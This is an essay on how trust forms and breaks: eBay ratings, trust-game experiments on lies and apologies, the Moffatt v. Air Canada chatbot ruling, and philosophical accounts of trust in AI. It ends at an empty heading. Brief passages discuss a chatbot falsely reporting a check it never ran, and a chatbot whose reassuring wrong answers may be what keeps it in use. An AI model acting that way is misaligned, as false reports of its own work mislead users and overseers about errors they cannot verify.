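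A careful buyer would have paid attention to those negatives. On one day in 1999, among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71 per cent of sales by those with clean records led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5 per cent for those with exactly one earlier blemish. The researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score. One account with 14 positives and two negatives scored 12, higher than the 11 of the clean account paired with it. But the sample was small, and buyers may also have discounted vague complaints from people with no ratings of their own.

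### After the first bad rating

Negative ratings look much more damaging in a study that followed sellers over time. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that a seller's sales grew by 5 per cent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller starting from 100 sales a week would reach 163 at the first rate and fall to 43 at the second.

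The two results are easier to reconcile given that eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings next to the score in 2003. In an earlier version of their paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after this change. Buyers' reactions to the ratings may also explain only part of the fall in sales. A seller who is losing interest may list fewer goods and pack them carelessly, and would then sell less even if nobody read the ratings.

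The seller's conduct also seems to change after the first negative rating. Later negatives arrived 25 per cent faster than the first, and each did less damage. Sellers may take less care because a spoiled record leaves them less to protect, or buyers may complain more readily about a seller who already has a complaint against him. Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negatives than usual just before they left. Diamond dealers face the same problem with their last transaction, but a dealer whose son will inherit the firm still has a reason to protect its reputation. Economists have suggested that letting a departing eBay seller sell his name would give him a similar reason, though buyers would then be judging the new owner by the previous owner's record.

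### Why almost every rating is good

Only 1 per cent of ratings were negative, but some dissatisfied buyers may have kept quiet, since they had reason to fear that a seller would answer a bad rating with one of his own. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, looked for such retaliation in some 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70 per cent of buyers and 70 per cent of sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49 per cent of transactions, but both did so in 64 per cent.

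Judging by the timing, sellers often seem to have left bad ratings in retaliation. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller's came second in more than 85 per cent of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one, but took about three days when the buyer's rating had been positive. Buyers seem to have understood the risk. When only the buyer left a bad rating, they had usually waited for the seller to rate first.

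Anger probably explains some of the retaliation, but retaliating also helped sellers by showing future buyers that they would answer a bad rating with one of their own. eBay also removed ratings if both parties agreed to withdraw them, so a seller who retaliated could offer to withdraw his rating if the buyer did the same. In *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015) tested this option in laboratory markets and found that it made disputes worse, although it was meant to help settle them. Traders distorted their ratings strategically, and both trust and trustworthiness fell.

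The researchers advised eBay on two possible fixes. The first was to keep ratings hidden so that neither party could base a rating on the other's. But satisfied customers often rate because they hope for a good rating in return, so they might stop rating. The second, which eBay chose in 2007, was to keep the old system and add detailed ratings that only buyers could give. A year later eBay also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, and the overall quality of the marketplace improved.

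Even without the threat, dissatisfied buyers often leave no negative rating. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that buyers complained to eBay much more often than they rated sellers negatively, so they proposed a measure that counts missing ratings against the seller. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, eBay's "percent positive" divides a seller's positive ratings by all the ratings received, while their "effective percent positive" divides them by all transactions. Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales. The first received 90 positive ratings and one negative, and the second received 50 positives and no negatives. eBay's measure puts the second seller ahead, with 100 per cent against 98.9, while the new measure puts the first ahead, with 90 per cent against 50. The new measure can be unfair to a seller whose satisfied customers don't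 bother to leave ratings, but there is no obvious reason why one seller should attract many more of these customers than another.

Kindness also distorts ratings. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, argue that people who do not want to harm a seller give a slightly better rating than they think the seller deserves. This raises the average, so the next customer has to give an even higher rating to avoid harming the seller. Eventually nearly everyone has top marks and the ratings no longer separate good sellers from mediocre ones. Fradkin and colleagues (2017) found the same reluctance on Airbnb, where 20 per cent of guests who privately said they would not recommend a host still gave a favourable public rating.

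### The price of a new name

An eBay seller with a bad record can register again with a new e-mail address. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how this affects a community that depends on reputation.

In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim gets −1. Everyone can look up the past choices made under any name. In every round, a few players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

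If names are permanent, players can treat newcomers well and cheat only those who cheated in the previous round, so nobody gains by cheating. This stops working if players can get new names for free, because a player can cheat, collect 2 instead of 1, and return in the next round as a newcomer whom everyone treats well.

The remedy is to make being new unpleasant. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who must cooperate anyway and gain full standing once they have been through this. Cheating an established player and then changing names gains 1. A newcomer who is cheated gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. For this to deter cheating, newcomers must expect to be cheated about half the time, if players usually stay for many rounds. Each instance reduces the two players' combined gain from 2 to 1, so the community loses about half a point for every person who joins.

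Treating newcomers poorly until they earn a good reputation seems unfair to the honest ones, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. A community could, for instance, treat newcomers well until somebody cheats and then have everyone punish everyone. This works in theory, but a single malicious player or accidental mistake would end cooperation across the whole community.

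The lower prices that Swanson's new accounts received look like such dues. A seller who cheats and starts again under a new name loses only the premium his old name earned, and only until he has built up the new one. For a dealer who sells fifty $15 lots a week, that premium is worth about $60 a week. Even if he could never rebuild it, the old name would be worth $2,940 by the diamond dealers' arithmetic, assuming a 98 per cent chance each week of staying in business. He could take in that much in four weeks by accepting payment and sending nothing.

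Suspicion has other drawbacks. Friedman and Resnick recount how a girl calling herself Kim, who said she was 15, deceived an online group of some 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards the members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put some newcomers off. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) treats the time needed to build a record as a cost of entering the market, which matters for competition as well as fairness.

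Charging for names would deter people from changing them, but a fee high enough to stop rich cheats may also keep out honest newcomers who are poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that each person can obtain only once in each community. A trusted intermediary would check the applicant's identity and certify the name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members could then stay anonymous but could not escape a bad record by changing names. It is harder to say what counts as one person among AI agents, whose operators can create many at once and fabricate their ratings.

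### Whether ratings make people more trusting

Someone used to checking ratings might become less willing to deal with a stranger who has none. Studies of contracts suggest such an effect, since people often trust less after experimenters remove a system of penalties than if there had never been one. Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, tested whether ratings have the same effect.

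In the first experiment, 101 students hired "agents" in an online market. In each round, a student had 10 points and decided how many to spend on an agent's services, which could turn out well or badly. Some students had no protection. Others had one of three kinds: a contract under which an agent would probably be fined for poor work, customer ratings of the agent, or dealing with the same agent every time. The agents were in fact computer programs that always did good work. After eight rounds, all the students moved to a market of strangers with no protection.

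Students with contracts had spent almost everything while the contracts lasted, but in the new market they spent less than students who had never had protection. Students who had dealt with a single partner were no more trusting than the unprotected group, while those who had used ratings spent about 1.6 points more than the unprotected group. Kuwabara then weakened the contracts until they produced no more trust than ratings did, and the ratings group still trusted more than the contract group once the protection was gone. His explanation is that people who rely on ratings still take a risk and so come to see themselves as trusting, while people with a contract attribute their trust to the contract.

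This may not carry over well to real markets, where some sellers cheat. An earlier experiment by Bohnet and Huck used real people on both sides, who cooperated about half the time or less. When their ratings disappeared, trust fell to the level of people who had never had ratings. Kuwabara also surveyed eBay users. Those with more positive ratings were more trusting in a game, but only if he had first asked them to think about their ratings. Being an active eBay user made no difference by itself. There is fairly good evidence that ratings do less harm than contracts, but only weak evidence that they make people more trusting in daily life.

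### The seller, the record or the platform

A seller who lists 36 Valentine postcards is committed to sending all 36 to the buyer. A buyer who believes he will do so trusts him, even if she has never met him and her only evidence is his ratings. She can rely on the ratings but not trust them, because they have no commitments. If the ratings are misleading, she would hardly feel betrayed by them, though she may feel betrayed by the seller or by people who rated him dishonestly.

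The buyer also depends on eBay, which decides what the record shows. A history that looks spotless as a score could look worrying as a percentage. In its early years eBay offered buyers little beyond the ratings, but it now commits to refunding those whose goods never arrive or do not match the listing. A buyer who trusts eBay to keep that commitment can order from a seller with no record, or even one she distrusts. She may still prefer a seller with good ratings if she is buying a birthday present, because a refund will not get it there in time.

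## How distrust forms after a broken promise

An eBay seller's first negative rating may follow an honest mistake or a lie, and sales figures don't show which. Psychologists and economists distinguish the two in the laboratory, where they control what a partner does and what he says about it. Most of these experiments involve small sums and strangers, so they are better evidence about how distrust starts than about how old friends fall out.

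### The trust game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the game that much of this research relies on. Two strangers have $10 each. The first can send any part of hers to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The second then decides how much to return. If she sends all $10, he has $40. He can give back $20, which leaves them both better off, or keep everything.

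Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) reports that 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and that they sent $5.16 on average, although a first player who expects selfishness should send nothing because a selfish second player would return nothing. They could not have been protecting a reputation or relying on a contract, since the players were anonymous and played only once. Sending money was not a clever investment either, since *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes a survey of such experiments which concluded that the return to trust is around zero, meaning that senders typically get back about what they sent.

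On Hawley's account, it is doubtful that this is trust, because the second player has promised nothing. A second player who returns nothing may seem mean to the first, but he hasn't broken his word. To study distrust, experimenters have to let the second player make a promise.

### Two bad rounds, with and without a lie

Knowledge at Wharton gives an everyday example of the comparison. A friend was supposed to return your rented film but forgot. Would you lend him another? Would you still do so if he had told you he had sent it back, and you then saw it on top of his television?

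In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) compared the two situations using a simplified trust game. They had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. The $6 grew to $18 if passed, and the partner then chose how much to return. The fictitious partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned the partner's choice even when they had kept their money, so everyone saw the same conduct.

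The conditions differed only in the messages participants received. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a handwritten note from their partner promising to return $12, and the other half received no promise. Before round 3, the researchers divided each half again, so that some people got a new promise, some an apology, some both and some neither. In the new promise, the partner gave his word to return $9 in every round, including the last. In the apology, he wrote that he had "really screwed up" and was very sorry, but he did not explain himself or offer to make up the loss.

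The lies worked in the first two rounds, when participants who received them passed the money about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. The next table gives the rates for rounds 3 to 6, when the partner behaved well. All these percentages are calculated from the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report.

| Message before round 3 | No earlier lies | After two false promises |
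|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% |
| Promise | 85% | 47% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% |

Among people who got no message before round 3, those who had been told lies and those who had been told nothing were equally unwilling to pass the money in that round. A gap opened afterwards, as the partner began to behave well, and reached 36 percentage points by round 6. People who had only lost money took the good conduct as a reason to try again, while many of those he had lied to did not. Hawley's distinction between distrusting someone and merely not relying on him fits this pattern well. Neither group relied on the partner in round 3, but only the people he had lied to had a broken promise to hold against him.

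Trust recovered much faster with a new promise if the partner had not lied before. The promise raised the passing rate by 58 percentage points in round 3, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by round 6, when the partner's conduct had provided the same reassurance. After lies, the promise raised the round 3 rate by only about 7 points. The apology had no measurable effect in either case, perhaps because it contained so little.

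At the end, participants also rated the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability on a scale from 1 to 7. By then he had kept his round 3 promise all five times. People he had never lied to gave him an average of 4.77, compared with 2.65 from people he had lied to.

Schweitzer and colleagues' conclusion that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers" goes further than their data. They observed four rounds of recovery and used a statistical model to project the rest. For people who got no later message, the projected eventual passing rate was about 89 per cent without lies and 52 per cent after them. The lies also persuaded more people to pass their money in the early rounds, so more of them lost it. Resentment of that loss may explain some of the apparent resentment of the lies.

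In another respect, the experiment makes recovery too easy. Participants saw the partner's good conduct whether or not they relied on him. Outside the laboratory, someone who stops lending to a friend no longer finds out whether the friend would have paid the money back. Baier's remark that trust is easily wounded and slow to heal may therefore be truer of ordinary life than of this game, in which trust recovered in a few rounds if the partner had not lied.

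Lying raised the partner's imaginary earnings at first and then lowered them. On average across all the later messages, the liar would have made $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a partner who took the money without promising anything. In the next four rounds he would have made $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48. Relative to the partner who promised nothing, he would have gained about $7 in total and then lost about $10. A liar who could leave after round 2, or come back under a new name, would have kept the $7.

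### Incompetence and dishonesty

People can also break a commitment because they lack the skill to keep it. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) found in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that such failures call for a different response than dishonesty does.

In one experiment, 200 students, mostly from graduate business courses, imagined that they were hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the candidate that her former employer's staff had accused her of understating a client's capital gains on a tax return. The alleged reason was either that she did not know the tax rules well enough or that she did it on purpose. She then either admitted the fault, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

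The accusation did a lot of harm even though the recruiter had no proof. In a pilot with 71 other students, willingness to hire her fell from 5.3 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale after she was accused of ignorance, and from 4.8 to 2.0 after she was accused of dishonesty.

Whether an apology or a denial helped her more depended on the accusation. When she was accused of ignorance, students rated her integrity at 5.3 if she apologised and 4.3 if she denied it. When she was accused of dishonesty, the ratings were 2.7 for an apology and 4.4 for a denial. Fuoli et al. report in *Denial outperforms apology* that later experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found the same pattern. According to *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), saying nothing is a poor choice in both cases because it neither disputes the accusation nor offers hope of improvement.

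Kim and colleagues explain this by what people think a single act reveals. A skilled person can have a bad day, but an unskilled one cannot produce excellent work, so one success counts for more than one failure. The reverse is true of honesty. Dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, when it suits them or somebody is watching, but people assume that an honest person never steals, so one embezzlement outweighs any number of later years of correct accounts. An apology for ignorance therefore admits little and suggests that the accountant will learn, while an apology for fraud confirms to people that the accountant is dishonest.

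This gives a guilty person a reason to deny fraud. In a second experiment, with 444 students, the researchers added a ruling by the state accountancy board that the candidate was guilty or innocent. When the board found her guilty of the dishonesty charge, students rated her integrity about equally low whether she had confessed (2.6) or lied about it (2.7), but they were much less willing to hire her if she had lied (2.8 compared with 4.1). When the board cleared her, she fared far better if she had denied the charge than if she had apologized. A false denial of fraud therefore helps mainly while nobody can check it, and exposure does little further harm to the liar's reputation for integrity because the fraud itself has already left it so low.

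Kim and colleagues suggest that managers should do more to reward people who own up. These experiments measure what makes people trust someone again, but a guilty accountant who persuades an employer to hire her again does not deserve that trust in Critch's sense.

### What one lie implies

Two short calculations show why it can be reasonable to treat a lie so differently from a mistake. Suppose a courier has delivered 50 parcels correctly and then honestly misreads an address. A simple way to estimate reliability from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to it, so that a perfect record never counts as certainty:

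*reliability* = (*successes* + 1) / (*attempts* + 2)

The mistake lowers the estimate from 51/52, or about 98 per cent, to 51/53, or about 96 per cent, so a customer has little reason to change couriers.

Now suppose that people come in two types. Five per cent are opportunists, who cheat in 20 per cent of their dealings. The rest cheat in only 0.1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they match the common belief that honest people almost never cheat while dishonest people usually behave well. Take 100,000 people who have each had one dealing. The 5,000 opportunists will have cheated 1,000 times, and the 95,000 others 95 times. If all anyone knows about a person is that he cheated in that dealing, the chance that he is an opportunist is

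1,000 / (1,000 + 95) ≈ 91 per cent

A courier's mistake is evidence of how often he makes mistakes, whereas a deceit is evidence of what sort of person he is. Suppose 5 per cent of people are habitual cheats, who cheat in one dealing in five, and everyone else cheats in one dealing in a thousand. If a man cheats once, the chance that he is a habitual cheat rises from 5 per cent to 91, and the chance that he will cheat next time rises from about 1 per cent to 18. It then takes 24 honest dealings in a row to bring the chance that he is a habitual cheat back down to 5 per cent.

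The 91 per cent applies only to a stranger. An opportunist who cheats one time in five is unlikely to go long without cheating, so a clean record before the deceit counts strongly in a person's favour. The figure falls to 53 per cent if the deceit follows ten honest dealings, 11 per cent if it follows twenty, and close to zero if it follows fifty. On these assumptions, a man with the courier's record who cheated once would most likely be an honest person who had a very unusual lapse.

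That conclusion depends on the opportunist cheating at random, but real opportunists choose when to cheat. Suppose this one cheats only when he thinks nobody will find out, and he knew that customers were checking all fifty earlier dealings. He would have behaved as well as an honest person in all fifty, so we can't use the record to tell which he is. If he is then caught cheating in the first dealing he thought was unchecked, the figure is 91 per cent again, as for a stranger. A long record protects someone's reputation only to the extent that it includes occasions when a dishonest person would have been tempted to cheat.

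### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Distrust can also spread from particular people to whole industries. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argued that trust in those who manage dangerous technologies is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic and colleagues showed people 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant, such as careful employee training or falsified records, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news affected trust more than good news did. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) re-analysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 and found that bad news averaged −4.73 and good news +3.07.

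Of the good news in the survey, a local board's authority to close the plant increased trust the most. Five years without problems ranked about halfway down the list, and one year ranked near the bottom. Respondents gave more weight to someone's power to hold the managers to account than to the managers' record.

The main objection to Slovic's conclusion is that many people already disliked nuclear power, and people readily believe news that fits what they think. Eiser and White tested this by attributing the same twelve events to either a nuclear company or a pharmaceutical company. Bad news had more effect for the nuclear company, but good news had more effect for the pharmaceutical company, which people viewed less negatively. Eiser had also surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. When he and his colleagues surveyed the same people again afterwards,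 opposition had grown only modestly, and people's views before the accident still predicted their views after it.

Other surveys support parts of both positions. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events had more effect than positive ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports evidence that the type of news and people's existing trust both matter. British trust in the people managing the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad publicity, but *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* describes a sharp rise by 2002. This is the hardest finding for Slovic to explain, because the asymmetry implies that trust recovers slowly.

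In a further experiment by Eiser and White, news of a good policy raised trust about twice as much as news of a single good event, and about as much as news of a bad policy lowered it. This makes sense if people judge news by how much conduct it covers. People learn little about a power plant from one safe day, but a rule that lets inspectors arrive at any time applies every day. A policy is also closer to a commitment, because people can later complain if the managers don't follow it.

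Bad opinions of individuals may be less fixed than Slovic's principle suggests. In experiments described by Scientific American, participants predicted how many electric shocks a fictional person would give for money. They rated the person who would give shocks for less money as nastier, but they were less confident in that rating and changed their predictions about that person more. *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (2018) interprets this as allowing people to forgive when a bad first impression turns out to be wrong. However, the fictional people had been callous without lying to the participants, and in the trust game the lie made people slow to forgive.

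### When a machine fails

People react differently to the same loss depending on whether a person chose it. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had Chinese students choose between a safe ¥10 and a gamble that paid either ¥15 or ¥8. Some students believed that a partner would decide the outcome and would keep the rest of the money if the student got ¥8. Others believed that a lottery would decide. The researchers then showed each student one result and asked how willing they were to gamble again, on a scale from 1 to 9. After a bad result, willingness averaged 6.3 with the lottery and 4.6 with the partner. Bad experiences with a partner also changed students' choices more than good ones did, though the difference was barely statistically significant. In a second experiment, students got a description instead of an experience, and the difference between the effects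 of good and bad news disappeared.

A lottery makes no promises, so people don't resent it for breaking one. It is harder to say whether a safety device makes a promise. Koehler and Gershoff (2003) studied products that cause the harm they are meant to prevent, such as an air bag that kills a driver when it inflates. They called this betrayal. Suppose that in 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers with one kind of air bag die. With another kind, only 100 die from the crash, but the air bag itself kills one more. The second kind is safer, with 101 deaths instead of 200. Yet when the researchers offered people choices like this for air bags, smoke alarms and vaccines, most preferred the more dangerous product if the safer one carried a 0.01 per cent chance of betrayal. When the same small extra risk had nothing to do with betrayal, most people chose the safer product.

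On Hawley's account, an air bag cannot betray anyone because it has no commitments, but its maker can, having sold it as protection. People may have had the maker in mind, or they may simply find a death caused by an air bag more horrible. Either way, they were willing to accept a larger risk to avoid such a death, which shows that a feeling of betrayal is a poor guide to which machine to rely on.

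An early result suggested that people judge machines more harshly than they judge each other for plain errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts made either by a statistical model or by a human, sometimes themselves. People who had watched the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily. This cost them money, because the model was better. By the courier calculation, they should instead have lowered their estimate of a forecaster only a little after one error, then chosen whichever forecaster had the higher estimate.

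The model in those experiments was a formula that produced numbers, so it could be wrong but could not falsely claim to have checked its work. A chatbot can make that claim, and it can also apologise and promise to do better, in much the same words as the partner in the trust game. Its users therefore have to distinguish errors from false assurances, as they would with a person. If a chatbot adds up a column wrongly, it is sensible to trust its arithmetic less. If it reports a check that it never ran, its other reports become doubtful too, including those that nobody has time to verify. This holds whether or not the chatbot intended to deceive, because the user has lost a way of finding out about errors.

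For AI, the two-types calculation needs to treat the model and the company separately. A company may run the same model for millions of people, so a false report to one of them is evidence about what the others are getting. Once the company replaces the model, the old model's record, good or bad, may no longer apply, but the company's own conduct is still relevant. California suspended the permits of the driverless-taxi operator Cruise in 2023 after a crash. The regulator said, among other complaints, that the company had misrepresented safety information.

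The accountant's apology for her ignorance helped because the students took it as a sign that she would learn. A chatbot's apology is a sign of improvement only if it leads to a change, either later in the conversation or in the next version of the model. A customer who reads that a mistake will not happen again needs to know whether anyone at the company has committed to preventing it.

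## A chatbot's promise and who had to keep it

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, a bereaved customer, that the airline would reduce a fare after the journey. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. Moffatt complained to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's mistake. It did not have to decide whether a chatbot can have commitments of its own, which philosophers still dispute.

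### What the chatbot told Moffatt

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to the website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by applying "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applying after the journey.

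An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 Canadian each way. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and later a ticket home for $845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, a representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

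Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have freed it from liability for anything its telephone staff told customers.

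The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why they should believe the linked page rather than the chatbot. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, the conditions on which it sells tickets, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been the difference between what Moffatt paid and the price of two bereavement fares, including taxes and charges, which is $670.88 by the figures in the ruling. Rivers made two addition errors, which cost Moffatt $20.

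### Carelessness or a broken promise

Air Canada lost because it had been careless, rather than because it had broken a promise. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and failed to take that care. Rivers also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money. In Hawley's terms, the airline failed to meet a commitment that came with its role as a seller.

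Moffatt ended up with roughly what they would have had if the airline had kept the chatbot's promise, but another customer might not. If an airline tests its chatbot thoroughly and it still gives one wrong answer, a customer who has to show carelessness might get nothing, even though they could have claimed the refund under a binding promise. Rivers found Air Canada careless, but the airline had given him no information about the chatbot, so he knew almost nothing about how the company had built or tested it. A better-prepared company could defend itself with test results and a copy of its terms.

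The ruling is also not a court decision, as the magazine Business Law Today notes. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental development of earlier law on people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

California has since passed a law against the kind of argument that Rivers found remarkable. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the resulting section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the reasoning is that if AI cannot be held accountable, the people and organisations behind it must be. The law removes only that defence and creates no new right to compensation.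 Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

Even a clear rule gives an airline little reason to fix its chatbot if few customers claim what they are owed. Suppose a chatbot saves an airline $5 for each conversation that staff would otherwise have handled, and one answer in a hundred costs a customer $650. If every misled customer recovered the money, mistakes would cost the airline an average of $6.50 per conversation, and it would lose money unless it improved or removed the chatbot. If only one misled customer in ten were as persistent as Moffatt, mistakes would cost 65 cents per conversation, and the airline could profitably leave the chatbot as it was.

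### If a clerk had said it

If a human clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, Moffatt would still have claimed against Air Canada, because a clerk at work speaks for the airline. The airline is the clerk's principal, meaning the party she acts for and that may have to answer for what she does. Nobody would expect the clerk to pay $650 out of her wages. Rivers's ruling therefore makes sense whether or not a chatbot can have commitments.

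But the clerk would also have commitments of her own, to do careful work for her employer and to tell customers the truth as far as she knows it. If she invented a refund policy to get rid of a caller, Moffatt could distrust her personally, and she might be ashamed or lose her job. A conscientious clerk might also ring a customer back to correct a mistake, even one that would never have reached a tribunal. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have such commitments.

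### Relying on the chatbot and trusting the airline

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. People can be confident in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But for Ryan, as for Baier, trust can be betrayed, and it rests on expecting the other party to act out of good will or because it ought to. An AI system has no feelings, so it cannot have good will, and nobody can hold it responsible for failing to do what it ought to do. People can only predict what it will do from its past performance, which Ryan counts as reliance.

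Ryan accepts that people can trust the individuals and organisations behind an AI system. eBay's users, for example, rely on its algorithms and trust the company. Similarly, Moffatt relied on the chatbot and trusted Air Canada, so only the airline could have betrayed him. Ryan also warns that calling AI trustworthy helps companies avoid responsibility, and suspects that carmakers would blame a self-driving car's own decisions for a crash if they could. Air Canada tried a similar defence with its chatbot.

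Ryan's point about feelings does not count against Hawley's account, because Hawley does not treat a commitment as a state of mind. An airline has no feelings, yet it can owe a passenger a refund. Ryan's point about responsibility is harder to answer, because commitments bring accountability, and Moffatt could not usefully have held the chatbot to account. It might have produced an apology, but could not have paid the refund or changed the airline's policy.

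One objection to Ryan is that if nobody can trust a chatbot, nobody can distrust one either. A customer who said "I don't trust that thing" would be mistaken and could only call it unreliable, which sounds like a milder complaint. But the customer can still distrust the airline. Moffatt could distrust Air Canada to keep its chatbot accurate and still trust the airline to fly a plane safely.

Other philosophers also say that trust in AI is really trust in people. Durán and Pozzi survey these views in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025). Margit Sutrop argues that by trusting AI we mean trusting those who develop, deploy and use it. Philip Nickel holds that a doctor who lets an AI system make some of her decisions trusts its designers "through" the system. Durán and Pozzi object that designers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do.

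This objection is weak in Moffatt's case. A passenger does not know who designed the chatbot, but she knows which airline put it on its website and invited her to ask it questions. The airline could accept responsibility for the chatbot's mistakes without predicting each one. New York's diamond dealers also took responsibility for the visitors they introduced, though they could not foresee everything a visitor might do.

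### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) want to show that an AI system can be trustworthy without having a human psychology. They first try to extend Hawley's account by saying that an AI system's commitments are whatever its design requires of it. But a bad design would then excuse the system's failures. If the designers of a cancer-detecting system left out the ability to recognise the simplest tumours, the system would miss those tumours and still keep all its commitments.

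A defender of Hawley could reply that some commitments come with a role. A doctor is committed to spotting simple tumours whatever her contract says, and perhaps any cancer-detecting system is too. Simion and Kelp answer that this commitment would also have to come from a design, and cancer-detecting systems in general do not have one, although each product does. They also object that Hawley's account too easily counts those who commit to little as trustworthy. A self-driving car that refused every destination would never break a commitment, but hardly anyone would call it trustworthy.

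A company could try to avoid these problems by publishing exactly what its system will do and asking customers to trust it only to do that. Customers could then hold the company to specific commitments, but the company would choose which ones to make. An airline could commit to a chatbot that answers within five seconds, and a quick wrong answer about refunds would meet that commitment.

Simion and Kelp themselves propose that obligations come from functions. A thing can get a function from its designer's intentions or from a history of success. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by doing so, which is why hearts still exist. A tool can have both kinds of function, and where they conflict, the one from past success takes priority. Cancer detectors remain in use because they find tumours, so the badly designed one fails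 to fulfil its function. An AI system is trustworthy if it has a strong enough tendency to do what its functions require.

On this view, the chatbot itself may have failed Moffatt. If airlines keep chatbots because the chatbots give customers correct information, one that misstates the refund policy is not doing what it should.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that functions can create norms for machines but notes that many AI systems have a function other than accuracy. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, exists to keep people watching, and in doing that it has led viewers to conspiracy theories. If every function counts, Simion and Kelp have to call that system trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. They could count only functions concerned with accuracy, but then they would have to deny trustworthiness to harmless systems such as AlphaCode,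 which Google's DeepMind built to write useful programs.

Carter also argues that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT for fluent conversation, even when this made it less accurate. An airline might likewise keep a chatbot because it reduces phone calls. A reassuring wrong answer can end a conversation as effectively as a correct one, so when the chatbot misled Moffatt, it may have been doing what kept it in use.

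Simion and Kelp could reply that only functions which benefit the user should count. But passengers can expect accurate answers about fares mainly because the airline invited them to ask, so accuracy is again the airline's commitment. It is also unclear to whom a machine would owe this obligation. A heart that stops has failed in its function, but it has not wronged anyone and owes no compensation. Moffatt could use their theory to criticise the chatbot, but not to identify anyone to claim the money from.

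### When people stop checking

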